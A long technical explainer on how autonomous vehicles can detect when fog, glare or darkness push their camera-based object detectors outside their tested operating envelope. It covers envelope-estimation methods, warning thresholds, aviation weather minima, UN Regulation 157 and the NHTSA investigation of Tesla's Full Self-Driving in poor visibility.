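A system can be outside its operating envelope even when each variable is within its tested range. Suppose testers covered fog down to a visibility of 50 metres by day, but tested darkness only in clear air. A car in fog at night can pass both range checks, although nobody has tested its detector in that combination. Accuracy may be much lower than in either condition alone, because the car's headlights light up the droplets in front of the lens.

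On a square plot with fog along one side and darkness along the other, all the tests lie on the two edges that meet at clear daylight. Separate range checks on fog and darkness accept the whole square. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every point, accepts only the triangle between the two edges. It rejects thick fog at midnight but still accepts medium fog at dusk, which is far from any test.

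Christensen and colleagues propose a method that follows the points more closely:

1. Every recorded condition becomes a point, with the variables scaled so that distances along different axes are comparable.
2. Each point has an affinity, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The typical gap between neighbouring points determines how quickly it falls.
3. For a new condition, the software combines the affinities α₁, α₂ and so on into a total of 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)… If two points nearby contribute 0.6 and 0.5, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80.
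4. The condition counts as inside if the total reaches a threshold. Engineers hold back some of the records and set the threshold so that it wrongly rejects no more than an agreed share of them, such as 10%.
5. If some conditions are known to be out of bounds, the software narrows the affinities around them until the total there is below a fixed limit.

A test of a new method for defining the operating envelope used records for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with one region of conditions left out. A convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from that region as inside the envelope, while the new method accepted 4.2%. After the region was marked as out of bounds, the new method accepted 0.55%.

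The method is quite cautious. With the threshold set to reject 10% of familiar conditions, it rejected 41% of the test points inside the known limits for vertical avoidance and 54% of those for horizontal avoidance, because the records had never covered large parts of what the limits allowed. A coverage flag should behave this way, but a car that raised one on half of its permitted driving would be of little use until someone had tested it in more of those conditions.

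The method also becomes harder to tune as variables are added. In an artificial example with five variables and few points, the accepted region overlapped the true one by at most 3% with the default width and by up to 59% with a narrower width at the same threshold. A system that accounts for fog, rain, sun height, glare and dirt on the lens would also have five variables.

Operating data don't show how accurate the model was, so developers with a performance profile could define the envelope using only the conditions in which the model met its requirement, and mark those in which it failed as out of bounds. This method still can't detect changes in a variable that isn't one of the envelope's axes, such as dirt on the lens.

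### How far away the detector has to work

A required recall of 0.80 is only a number until someone connects it with a task. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this connection for a car that has to stop at a stop sign. The car needs to recognise the sign before it is too close to stop, and its stopping distance in metres is

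stopping distance = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

Here s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction between tyres and road. At 48 km/h (30 miles an hour) with a reaction time of one second, this gives:

| Road | Friction | Reaction | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.75 | 13.4 m | 12.4 m | 25.8 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.25 | 13.4 m | 37.3 m | 50.7 m |

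Each of these distances implies a minimum visibility. The stop-sign detector that stays accurate up to a haze level of 0.5 needs a visibility of about 4.3 times the distance to the sign. At 48 km/h, that is 112 metres on the dry road and 219 metres on the wet one. In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, the car would therefore be inside its envelope on dry asphalt but outside it on wet asphalt. The true limits are probably stricter, because a distant sign is also smaller in the picture.

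The NIST team then simulated the approach to the sign in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They ran five detectors on every frame: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR, all trained on COCO. Each detector gave a confidence that there was a stop sign, and the team counted any confidence below 0.20 as zero. A run was safe if the average of the five confidences reached 0.75 before the car was within 25.55 metres of the sign and didn't drop below 0.75 after that. This is a strict test, since four detectors at 0.90 and one that misses the sign average only 0.72.

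The first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction, from a clear view of the sign to a heavily disguised one. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more obstacles, including trees, bushes and graffiti on the sign.

Fog density and sun height mattered most. In the YOLOv8 results shown, confidence fell steadily as fog density rose from 0 to 67%, whatever the obstruction. Perception was most erratic in dense fog with a low sun, which meant fog at night, since the lowest sun in this set was 10° below the horizon. Checking the range of each variable separately misses this kind of combination.

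A parked ambulance partly hiding the sign delayed recognition more than bad weather did. In clear weather with the ambulance present, average confidence did not reach 0.75 until 13.55 metres from the sign, at least twelve metres closer than without the ambulance. With the same ambulance at night, in moderate rain and fog under heavy cloud, confidence reached 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres, so these conditions shortened the distance by about two metres more.

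The team also drove a real car towards a stop sign partly blocked by a person. At 25 miles an hour, average confidence was about zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and did not pass 0.75 until around 13 metres. All five detectors missed the sign, so they agreed almost perfectly, and a monitor that flags disagreement between models would not have raised an alarm.

The study's simulator, CARLA, simplifies weather and omits motion blur, and the two real drives described had no fog. The team used the dry-road distance for the rainy scenarios, so a run that passed at 26 metres could have failed on a road that required 51. The study measured average confidence rather than recall, so its results can't be used directly as a performance profile.

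### Threshold, margin and delay

Once the limit is known, the software has to decide when a reading is bad enough. For the made-up detector with its limit at 125 metres, a flag at a reading of exactly 125 would often come too late, because the sensor can read too high. Suppose that its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10% of the true visibility. The table gives the chance of a mistake on a single reading in fog that is slightly too thick (120 metres) and in fog that is acceptable (160 metres):

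| Flag goes up below | Missed warning at 120 m | Needless flag at 160 m |
|---|---|---|
| 125 m | 34% | 1% |
| 140 m | 5% | 11% |
| 155 m | 0.2% | 38% |

Each extra metre of margin reduces missed warnings but adds needless ones. If a missed warning does harm M and a needless warning does harm N, the system should warn whenever the probability of being outside the envelope exceeds N/(N + M). If a missed warning is 50 times as bad as a needless one, that threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The probabilities from Bayes' rule can be compared with this threshold directly. A better sensor reduces both kinds of mistake, and so does a better detector, because it moves the limit further from ordinary weather.

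A single threshold also makes the flag flicker. If true visibility is steady at 140 metres and the flag goes up below 140, about half the readings fall on each side, and the car could brake and accelerate every few seconds. The usual remedy is to make the flag harder to clear than to raise. For example, it might go up below 140 metres and clear only after readings have stayed above 170 for 30 seconds. At 108 km/h, the car would then drive cautiously for at least 900 metres after leaving the fog, which is a minor drawback.

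A delay in raising the flag is more dangerous than a delay in clearing it. Software could wait for two low readings out of three, so that a single splash of spray doesn't trigger the flag. If 2% of readings are false and independent, this cuts false flags to about 0.12%. But at one reading per second, it delays the flag by at least another second, during which the vehicle travels 30 metres.

The system also has to raise the flag early enough to leave time for the response. If visibility is falling by 5 metres every second and the car needs ten seconds to hand over to its driver, the system should raise the flag while visibility is still 50 metres above the limit.

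### Learning the limits from errors

Developers don't have to choose every threshold themselves. The monitor of Salvi and colleagues learns readable fuzzy rules, in which a picture can belong to a group to some degree instead of simply being in or out. The researchers used 6,127 labelled pictures from BDD100K for learning and 2,626 for checking, with YOLOv5x6 as the detector.

Each group has a typical member, its prototype. A picture's membership is 1 if its conditions equal the prototype's, and it falls as they move away:

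membership = 1 / (1 + d²/σ²)

where d is the distance from the prototype and σ describes the spread of the group. A picture at distance σ therefore has a membership of 0.5. The software takes in pictures one at a time, starts a new group when a picture fits none of the existing ones, and learns from the detector's misses whether each group is reliable.

Besides dark city streets on clear nights, the rules mark as unreliable a group whose prototype is an overcast day on a city street with a brightness of 111. Salvi and colleagues wrote the groups up as an operational design domain (ODD) in the format of the international standard ISO 34503. The ODD allows clear, snowy, overcast and partly cloudy weather, and excludes the two unreliable cases. Fog and rain are not among the allowed weather types, so a check against the ODD would flag both.

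These rules are easy to read, but the safety case built on them is weak. In the eight groups that remained, the estimated rate was about 0.23 dangerous misses per encounter with a stopped car. If the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, as Salvi and colleagues assume, that means one dangerous miss every 2.2 kilometres. The true rate should be far lower, because they count every missed frame as a crash, whereas their tracking software would tolerate several. Even so, the evidence can't yet support a claim of safety.

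They compared the monitor with four others on the checking pictures that fell inside the ODD. These figures, calculated from their results, are for missed objects of any kind, not only stopped cars:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51% | 39% |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 39% | 40% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 35% |
| Neural network | 7% | 9% |
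| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 2% |

The paper's abstract reports a larger safety gain for the fuzzy monitor than for the others, but the fuzzy monitor caught the smallest share of errors. Its advantage is in availability, the share of time the system can be used, mainly because it rejected only about 3% of pictures. The other figures also need caution, because random guessing should reject right and wrong results equally often, and a gap of 51% to 39% is too wide to be chance with about 2,300 pictures. The overall share of errors also differs between the rows, although all five monitors should have been tested with the same detector on the same pictures.

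The rules seem more useful for defining an operating envelope than for detecting when the system has left it. An engineer who reads that dark, low-contrast streets are a problem can test that condition properly and add it to the profile as an axis.

### Several monitors in a row

Combining monitors catches more errors but rejects more correct results. In their runway tests, Dario and colleagues also ran all three monitors in sequence, checking the position first, then the picture, then the detector's internal signals. On pictures without added fog, the three together caught 48% of the detector's errors but rejected correct results on 31% of all pictures.

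Together, the three monitors rejected about 41% of the pictures. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the monitors did only a little better than chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

In thick fog, the picture and signal monitors together rejected almost 96% of the pictures. About 20% of the few they accepted were still wrong, the same rate as in clear air without a monitor. In effect, this detector could not be used for landing in fog. A visibility reading could have imposed the same restriction more simply and with a reason the pilot could understand.

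The experiment's declared conditions included clear daylight without fog or rain, but its data contained no weather records, so the first monitor could check only position and angles. It checked each of six variables against its own range, so it would have passed an aircraft at the extreme of all six at once. Only 64% of the 12,212 training pictures were within the declared range, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training.

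### What the car does next

A flag is useful only if the car can do something safer than carry on. The responses differ greatly in how long they take. At 108 km/h, and without counting any reaction time:

| Response | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to another model already in memory | about 1 frame (1/30 s) | 1 m |
| Slow to 60 km/h at a gentle 3 m/s² | 4.4 s | 104 m |
| Stop at a firm 5 m/s² | 6 s | 90 m |
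| Hand over to a driver who has 10 seconds to respond | 10 s | 300 m |

Slowing down is often the best response because it changes the requirement as well as the risk. A slower car needs to recognise a sign from less far away, so it can tolerate thicker fog. With the NIST study's formula and the stop-sign detector that fails beyond a haze level of 0.5, the highest speed at which the car can still stop is:

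| Visibility | Sign recognised from | Top speed, dry road | Top speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 46 m | 71 km/h | 46 km/h |
| 100 m | 23 m | 45 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 50 m | 12 m | 27 km/h | 20 km/h |

With a table like this, the profile lowers the speed limit as the fog thickens, and the car needs a flag only when the permitted speed is too low for the road. This approach doesn't help with a coverage flag, because the detector's range is unknown in conditions the tests didn't cover.

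Switching models is quickest, and it can help because the accuracy curves of two models sometimes cross. *Context and Noise Aware Resilience for Autonomous Driving Applications* (Alikhani, Kanduri and colleagues, 2024) compared detectors on nuScenes scenes with and without input noise. The largest model did best on clean images, but a reduced version that took half the time did better on all the noisy ones. Choosing the best model for each scene and type of noise ran up to 1.83 times as fast as always using the model that was best on clean input, with about the same confidence scores. The choice relied on stored results for each condition, so it needs much the same tests as a performance profile. Alikhani and colleagues call the study work in progress, and they report confidence instead of the share of objects found.

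A second model on the same camera can't detect a pedestrian completely hidden by fog. The car then has to rely on another sensor, such as the radar that detected a test car in every condition in the Ingolstadt hall. Radar can help the car avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, but it can't read a stop sign, so the car may still have to slow down.

Handing control to the driver is the slowest response. If it takes ten seconds, a car at 108 km/h travels 300 metres in that time, so when a fog bank starts 80 metres ahead, the car has to brake while it asks the driver to take over. The driver then has to drive in the same fog that made the camera fail.

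Stopping isn't automatically safe either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that an immediate stop can be hazardous if a robot is balancing or carrying a load, and that the safest response depends on the task. A car that stops in a motorway lane in thick fog may be hit from behind by a driver who can't see it. Pulling onto the hard shoulder first would be safer, but the car must be able to detect the shoulder.

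### Weather minima in aviation

Aviation has long used measured weather to decide whether an operation may go ahead. Under the UK rule *CAT.OP.MPA.305 Commencement and continuation of approach*, published by the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, an aeroplane on an instrument approach must not continue below 1,000 feet above the airfield if the reported visibility is less than the minimum for the runway.

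In a comment published by CHIRP, a British programme for confidential safety reports, the CAA explains that the reading determines whether the ban applies, even if the pilot can see the runway from above 1,000 feet. Visibility can be worse near the ground, and pilots have lost sight of the runway in the last stages of an approach. For a car, this would mean that a detector's high confidence shouldn't cancel a flag from the visibility sensor.

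If the reported visibility drops after the aircraft has descended below 1,000 feet, the pilot may continue. The pilot must still see the required runway features by a set height, and must climb away if they are not in sight by then or disappear later. The weather limit and the direct check therefore apply at different times, and both leave room for a safe climb, whereas a car in fog rarely has as good an escape.

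The CAA's *AMC1 CAT.OP.MPA.305(a) Commencement and continuation of approach* also sets an order of substitutes for a missing reading. Pilots should use the reading at the touchdown end of the runway, or the midpoint reading if there is none. If both are missing, they should use a value converted from the general visibility report, except in some low-visibility operations. A car whose scatter sensor fails could use a similar list, with a wider margin for each substitute.

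European guidance for helicopters, EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-CAT* (2022), recommends setting take-off minima as visibility limits that reflect both the site and the aircraft's equipment, and not taking off in worse conditions. An operating envelope sets similar limits for a detector, but derives them from a measured accuracy curve. Visibility is easier to measure for take-off, because the airport's instruments stand beside the runway that the aircraft is about to use.

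### What Regulation 157 requires

For cars, the closest equivalent is UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's supervision. The version in force since January 2023, published by the UN (2023), allows speeds up to 130 km/h, compared with 60 km/h in the original. It ties top speed to detection range, which is the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target:

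| Top speed | Minimum forward detection range |
|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m |

The figures assume braking at 5 m/s². Stopping from 130 km/h then takes 130 metres, so the 150-metre minimum leaves 20 metres, or about half a second, for everything that has to happen before the brakes act. On the wet road in the NIST study, braking alone would take about 270 metres. The regulation states that slippery roads and other conditions can make its figures unattainable, and requires the car to lower its maximum speed to suit its actual detection range and braking.

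The rules distinguish the top speed that the manufacturer declares for optimum conditions from the maximum operational speed, which the car selects for the current environment and the state of its sensors. This is similar to the difference between a declared ODD and an operating envelope that changes with the weather. The system must also detect conditions that shorten its detection range and compensate for them, for example by not switching on, returning control to the driver, or slowing down when visibility is too low.

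The regulation lists bad weather among the events that can require the car to ask the driver to take over. The car must then step up the warning within four seconds and bring itself to a minimum-risk state if the driver doesn't respond.

The paragraph on shortened detection range sets no minimum visibility in metres and no method of measuring it. The manufacturer describes its strategy, and an approved testing body assesses it. A performance profile could supply the missing evidence by showing the visibility at which the detection range falls below, say, 90 metres, which is too short for driving at 100 km/h.

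Another provision requires the system to check its own performance. For example, after each start it should have detected at least one object at or beyond its declared range. Because this check measures detection directly instead of the weather, it could reveal mud on the lens or a failing camera, which a visibility sensor would not register. But one distant detection is weak evidence. It doesn't show how many objects the system missed, and a detection in clear air doesn't show that the system will work in fog farther along the road.

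The rules are looser for driver assistance, where the driver remains responsible throughout. A separate UN regulation allows for such a system failing to recognise certain environmental conditions, and the driver is expected to be in control at all times. This works only if the driver can see that the system is no longer working reliably, or is warned early enough to act. In the Tesla crashes under investigation in the United States, the alerts came late.

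## A field case: Tesla's detection of degraded visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, accelerates and brakes a car while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began to investigate how FSD performs in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had driven into an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, that car was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s.

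In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened this phase, lists 3.2 million vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, and nine crashes, up from four, still with one death. Investigators are also analysing six more recent incidents. NHTSA has not found a defect, and an engineering analysis can end without a recall.

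The alleged defect also became narrower. The 2024 allegation was that the system failed to react appropriately to reduced visibility. Since 2026, the allegation has been that Tesla's monitor fails to detect when the system is degraded and warn the driver. The case now depends less on how well FSD performs in fog than on whether the monitor warns the driver in time.

### A monitor without an independent sensor

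In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from radar and cameras to cameras alone and sent out a software update with what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. This run-time monitor is meant to recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough and alert the driver. Because Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies only on cameras, the same glare or fog can impair both the driving software and the monitor.

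In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed.

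Three out of nine is a weak result, and "might have affected" is a weaker claim than "would have prevented". With only nine cases, the true share could be anywhere between about 7% and 70%, even if they were a random selection of such crashes. NHTSA also selected these cases because they ended in a crash, so they can't show how often the monitor warns drivers in time.

The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate in fog would also require the miles driven in fog. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility.

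### Asking for a performance profile

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Request 8 comes very close to asking for a performance profile. It covers clear, well-lit conditions, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight, and for each one NHTSA wants:

- the maximum distance at which the system detects an object
- the maximum distance at which it can classify the object
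- how accurately it measures relative speed

For conditions that vary in severity, Tesla should also give the environmental parameters, such as visibility range or fog density. NHTSA says the figures should illustrate the system's "operating envelope". If Tesla has no such figures, it has to supply comparable test data, or explain how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions and on what basis. It therefore seems that NHTSA did not know whether Tesla had ever measured these curves.

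A curve of recall against distance is more informative than a maximum detection distance. Suppose that at a visibility of 200 metres, a system finds 95% of stopped cars at 60 metres, 70% at 100 metres and 20% at 140 metres. Its maximum detection distance could be 60 or 140 metres, depending on how often it has to succeed. NHTSA did not specify a success rate, so Tesla's answer will be hard to interpret unless Tesla gives one.

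Glare is harder than fog to plot on the axis of a profile. NHTSA defines reduced visibility by its effect, as conditions that the vehicle can't clear and that stop the system from classifying objects or the path ahead. It notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may deal with darkness. This definition works for an investigation, but it doesn't include a quantity to plot. For glare, the closest equivalent to visibility in metres might be the angle between the sun and the camera's line of sight, together with the sun's brightness.

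### How early the alert has to come

For each condition in which the system hands control back to the driver, NHTSA asks in Request 7 how long the system takes to recognise the condition once it comes into view, decide whether to stay engaged, alert the driver and disengage. It also asks whether the car brakes or steers in the meantime.

These times determine how far ahead the monitor has to look. Here is an invented example for a car at 108 km/h with a stationary vehicle in its lane:

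| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor recognises the fog | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| Monitor issues the alert | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Driver understands and starts to brake | 2.5 s | 75 m |
| Car stops, braking at 5 m/s² | 6.0 s | 90 m |
| Total | 10.0 s | 210 m |

In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, a vehicle 210 metres away keeps only 1.5% of its contrast, so the camera would almost certainly not detect it yet. A monitor that waits until the software loses track of an object would therefore warn too late. It has to respond to the fog itself, before there is an object to track.

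Request 9 would let investigators do this calculation for each real crash, since it covers the time between the last visibility alert and the crash, and the speed at impact. NHTSA also asks which reduced-visibility conditions the system can't recognise. Tesla can list only the ones it knows about, so its answer may leave out the most dangerous conditions.

### The monitor's own errors

Request 15 covers two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA asks for their numbers of true and false positives and negatives, their thresholds, their dataset sizes, and how many examples show fog, glare or dust. It also asks for ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers a warning. These questions suggest that Tesla's monitor is a trained classifier working on camera images, like the image-based monitors described earlier.

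The error counts also depend on the share of degraded images in the test set. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of degraded images and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If half the test images are degraded, 99% of its alerts are correct, but on a road where one image in 1,000 is degraded, only 8% of its alerts are correct.

If people labelled the monitor's training images "fog" or "glare", Tesla's monitor may have the same weakness as the runway monitor that detected fog but not the detector's errors. NHTSA could check for this by comparing Tesla's answers to Requests 8 and 15, if Tesla took the measurements for both in the same conditions.

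Two other requests concern false alarms. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and requests any safety tests of the change. It also asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, including any increase in missed detections. Fewer false alarms can make drivers take the remaining alerts more seriously, but a silent yellow message is easier to overlook. Without Tesla's test results, we can't tell which effect was larger.

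### Tesla's position

Tesla says better cameras and software can handle these conditions. NHTSA's closing document for the first phase, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), cites an April 2025 earnings call in which the company announced what it called a breakthrough, direct photon counting. Tesla says this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The term appears to mean that the neural network receives the sensor's raw light readings, before the usual processing turns them into a picture.

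This could well help with glare, because processing can discard detail in very bright areas. Fog, however, removes contrast before the light reaches the camera. Finer readings might recover some of that contrast. In the dense fog of the earlier example, a coat 80 metres away differs from the veil by less than one step on a scale of 256 levels, but by about 13 steps on a scale of 4,096. But random variation in the light can be larger than that difference in any single pixel. Even if Tesla's statement about glare is entirely right, it doesn't cover fog or dust.

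Tesla's public statements go further than this. The company has said on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied to a posted video saying that the software struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight by claiming that it "can operate in all conditions". In Request 12, NHTSA lists 15 such statements and asks whether each accurately describes the system's capabilities as designed and, separately, its capabilities as demonstrated in testing or use. NHTSA's distinction matches the one between a declared operational design domain (ODD) and a measured operating envelope. "All conditions" is an ODD without limits, and to support it, the profile would have to stay above the requirement in the thickest fog.

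Musk has also defended removing radar. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that cameras had become so good that radar worsened the signal-to-noise ratio. He also argued that people drive with their eyes. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), which is openly critical of the company, reports that Musk privately accepted that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said none existed at the time.

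Musk could be right about average safety even if radar would have helped in these nine crashes. Suppose that 1% of miles are in fog, where crashes are five times as frequent as in clear air. If radar halved the crashes in fog but its false signals caused 3% more in clear air, the total would rise by about 0.5%. A separate profile for fog would show radar's benefit there. The car could then use radar only when visibility is low, which would avoid most of the extra crashes in clear air.

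NHTSA is also seeking background on an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would help in such crashes, but says it doesn't know what the document contains.

Tesla's own statistics are far more favourable than the investigation's findings. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) gives Tesla's figures as one major collision per 6.0 million miles driven with FSD, one per 2.0 million miles for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, and one per 0.66 million miles for the average US driver. These figures are averages over all driving, so they could be just as good even if FSD were much worse than a human driver in fog.

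Tesla and NHTSA also use different time windows for crashes. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the software was active in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's request goes back 15 seconds. If a monitor detected fog late and disengaged FSD eight seconds before impact, the crash would fall within NHTSA's request but not Tesla's statistics.

### Whether a weather sensor would have helped

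A visibility sensor on the car might have given an earlier warning in fog, at least if the fog already surrounded the car. It would probably have detected airborne dust too, but its visibility estimate, which is calculated from scattered light, would have been less accurate. In sun glare, it would have measured clear air and given no warning. NHTSA hasn't published how many of the nine crashes involved each condition, so nobody outside the investigation can tell in how many of them the sensor might have detected the problem.

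A car can use its clock, location and heading to calculate when the sun will shine into its forward camera, so it may not need a sensor to predict glare. The calculation wouldn't show whether a cloud or building blocked the sun, but the system could assume that nothing did. If the vision model's accuracy had been measured at different sun angles, the system could slow the car or warn the driver before a turn into the glare, even if the camera hadn't detected a problem.

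Even with a warning, safety would still depend on the driver's response. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening. It has therefore asked for any studies of how quickly drivers react and of what buyers believe the system can do in poor visibility. A driver making an espresso, as shown in a promotional video on NHTSA's list, would need far longer than the 2.5 seconds assumed in the table.

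### The case in December 2026

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, the company asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, and NHTSA agreed (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). This moved the deadline for the answers on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and false braking to 23 September. The answers to Requests 7, 8 and 15, on detection distances, response times and error counts, were still due in August.

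No public version of Tesla's answers had appeared by early December. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as open, and NHTSA has not since announced a recall or a decision to close the case.

The answers may never become public. After an earlier round of questions, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that Tesla had requested confidentiality for its entire response, so no public version existed. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) for data on eight incidents, Tesla argues that publication would cause substantial competitive harm by revealing details of its software and the software's capability. A manufacturer has some reason to protect its training data and code, but less reason to withhold a table of detection distance against visibility, which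 would help drivers judge when to take over and reveal little about how the software works.

Meanwhile, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November, with a new vision encoder, the part of the network that processes camera images. The company says version 15 handles safety-critical cases 25 times better, but hasn't said what it is comparing with or how it defines a critical intervention. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), also list improved speed handling in bad weather and less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving modes.

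Any detection distances Tesla sent in August were measured on earlier software. Version 15 has a new vision encoder, which could make the distances in fog longer or shorter. Tesla would have to repeat the measurements on version 15 before anyone could use them to set a limit for the cars now receiving that version.
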